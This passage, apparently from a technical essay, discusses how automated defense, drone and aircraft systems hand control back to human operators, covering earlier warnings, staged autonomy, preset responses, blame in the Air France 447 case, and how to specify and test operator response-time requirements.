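The captain's return shows how hard it is to join an emergency partway through. He had missed the first 90 seconds, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. An analyst who takes over from the surveillance drone after hours of relying on its labels faces a milder version of this problem. The ground station should give the analyst a short summary of what failed, when, and which earlier labels are still reliable.

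### Alternatives to a sudden handback

A program can warn the operator earlier. Detecting the missile at 9 kilometers instead of 6 would add 10 seconds, more than any improvement to the alarm could save. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend longer-range sensors over new kinds of alert, from which they expect only small gains. The system can also send a preliminary warning after the first failed check, so that the operator is already looking at the contact if a handback follows. Most of these warnings will not lead to a handback, so they should be quieter than the handback alarm and require no response.

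Another option is to reduce the system's autonomy in stages. A ship's defense system that cannot identify a contact could keep tracking it and aiming the gun, leaving the operator only the decision to fire, which is much less work than taking over the whole engagement. On Air France 447, by contrast, the pilots within seconds lost the autopilot, the automatic thrust and some of the protections against stalling, and may not have realized that the protections were gone. The drawback of stages is that a system with four modes has 12 possible transitions between them, all of which need testing, and the operator always has to know which mode is active.

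The system can also take a holding action, such as a temporary fallback state described earlier, to give people more time. A drone can circle while an analyst studies the video. If an aircraft loses its airspeed readings, software might hold the nose angle and engine thrust steady for half a minute while the pilots work out what is wrong, although this function would need its own hazard analysis. A ship can turn or launch decoys, but the missile keeps coming, so a holding action cannot extend the 20 seconds.

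If a person cannot respond in time, the program should not require a handback. Against the missile traveling at 600 meters per second, the ship has 8.5 seconds between detection and its last chance to fire. An operator who may need 10.7 seconds cannot be the fallback, however quickly the system detects its own uncertainty. In that case, the commander has to choose the response before the watch begins, based on what is likely to be in the area, and the operator keeps a control to stop that response.

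Presetting a response moves human judgment to an earlier time, when the commander knows less about the contact. A preset response of "fire" is especially dangerous because it applies when the software is unsure. It should therefore depend on several conditions, such as the contact's height, course and speed. Speed alone is not enough, since an airliner can cruise at about 250 meters a second. If the commander cannot find conditions that reliably separate missiles from airliners, the commander can only hold fire or keep the ship out of that area.

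### Whether handback shifts the blame

Critics argue that handback protects a system's designers more than its users. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to a summary by EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, the operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions, whether or not anyone intended this. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) calls the crash of Air France Flight 447 the clearest example.

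The ship example shows how this could happen without bad faith. If the system gives operators 5 seconds to take over and 24% of them need longer, the designers have built in a failure in almost one handback in four, but the log would record each failure as "Operator did not respond".

One reply is that mistakes would still happen without the operator. A person may know that a friendly jet is due back, or may recognize a voice on the radio, and without handback nobody could use that knowledge. Another reply is that blame need not stay with the operator. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

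The ruling offers limited reassurance to a weapon operator. It came 17 years after the crash and fined each company €225,000, and both said they would appeal. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding some imprudence but no certain causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Military cases would also raise different legal questions.

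The critics' argument is strongest when the system hands back control with less time left than a slow but competent operator needs. A handback that gives a trained person enough time and information is a fair division of work. So that reviewers can tell these cases apart afterwards, the system should record how much time was left at each alert and what the screen showed. A named official should also approve the time allowed, so that whoever was on watch is not held responsible for an impossible deadline.

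### A requirement and a trial

The requirement should use the slow end of measured response times. With the illustrative figures above, it might read:

"If the system cannot identify an approaching contact, it shall, within 6 seconds of detection, sound an alarm and show the cause and the time left to fire. If at least 11 seconds are left, the operator shall decide. If less time is left, or the operator has not decided by the deadline, the system shall carry out the response the commander chose before the watch. The operator shall be able to stop that response at any time."

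The 11-second figure is rounded up from 10.7 seconds, which only the slowest 1% would exceed. A program should replace it with a figure from its own operators, then check the new figure with different operators. The requirement for operators might be: "At least 95% of trained operators shall make a correct decision and carry it out within 11 seconds of the alarm, both at the end of a quiet watch and during a busy one."

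The quiet condition could follow Cummings and colleagues, with the handback coming near the end of a four-hour night watch in which little has happened. In the busy condition, operators would handle radio traffic, other contacts and competing alarms. Operators who also review deferred cases should have their normal backlog. Under the Department of Defense manual for operational testing, testers evaluate the instructions users receive, so the operators should have only the training and checklists a real crew would get.

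Each operator's first handback matters most, because only the first is a complete surprise. In the driving studies, people were about one second faster the second time. Testing six operators ten times each would therefore not replace testing 60 operators once each. As with the 59 launcher labels in snow, 59 successes by 59 operators would support a success rate of at least 95%. But if the true rate is 99%, the chance of passing this test is only 55%. Testing 93 operators and allowing one failure raises that chance to 76%.

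Testing both conditions this way would take 186 operators, which may be more than a program can find. The program could still support a claim of a 90% success rate with 29 successes out of 29 in each condition.

Testers should count an operator who never responds as a failure instead of dropping that result from the average. They should stop the clock when the correct action takes effect, not when the operator first touches a control. The test should include both hostile and friendly contacts, with enough information on the screen to tell them apart, so that an operator who always fires fails. Testers could also record how long operators take to look at the alert, as *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response* (2025) did with pilots controlling several drones. If operators look at once but decide late, the problem is probably the message rather than the alarm.

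Afterwards, testers should ask each operator what had failed. Someone who gave the right answer for the wrong reason may not do so again.

The missile's speed sets the deadline, so the program cannot extend it. If too many operators miss the deadline, the program can make the system detect uncertainty sooner, narrow the operator's decision or train the crews better. If none of these is enough, the program should remove the handback for that threat and have the commander choose the response in advance.
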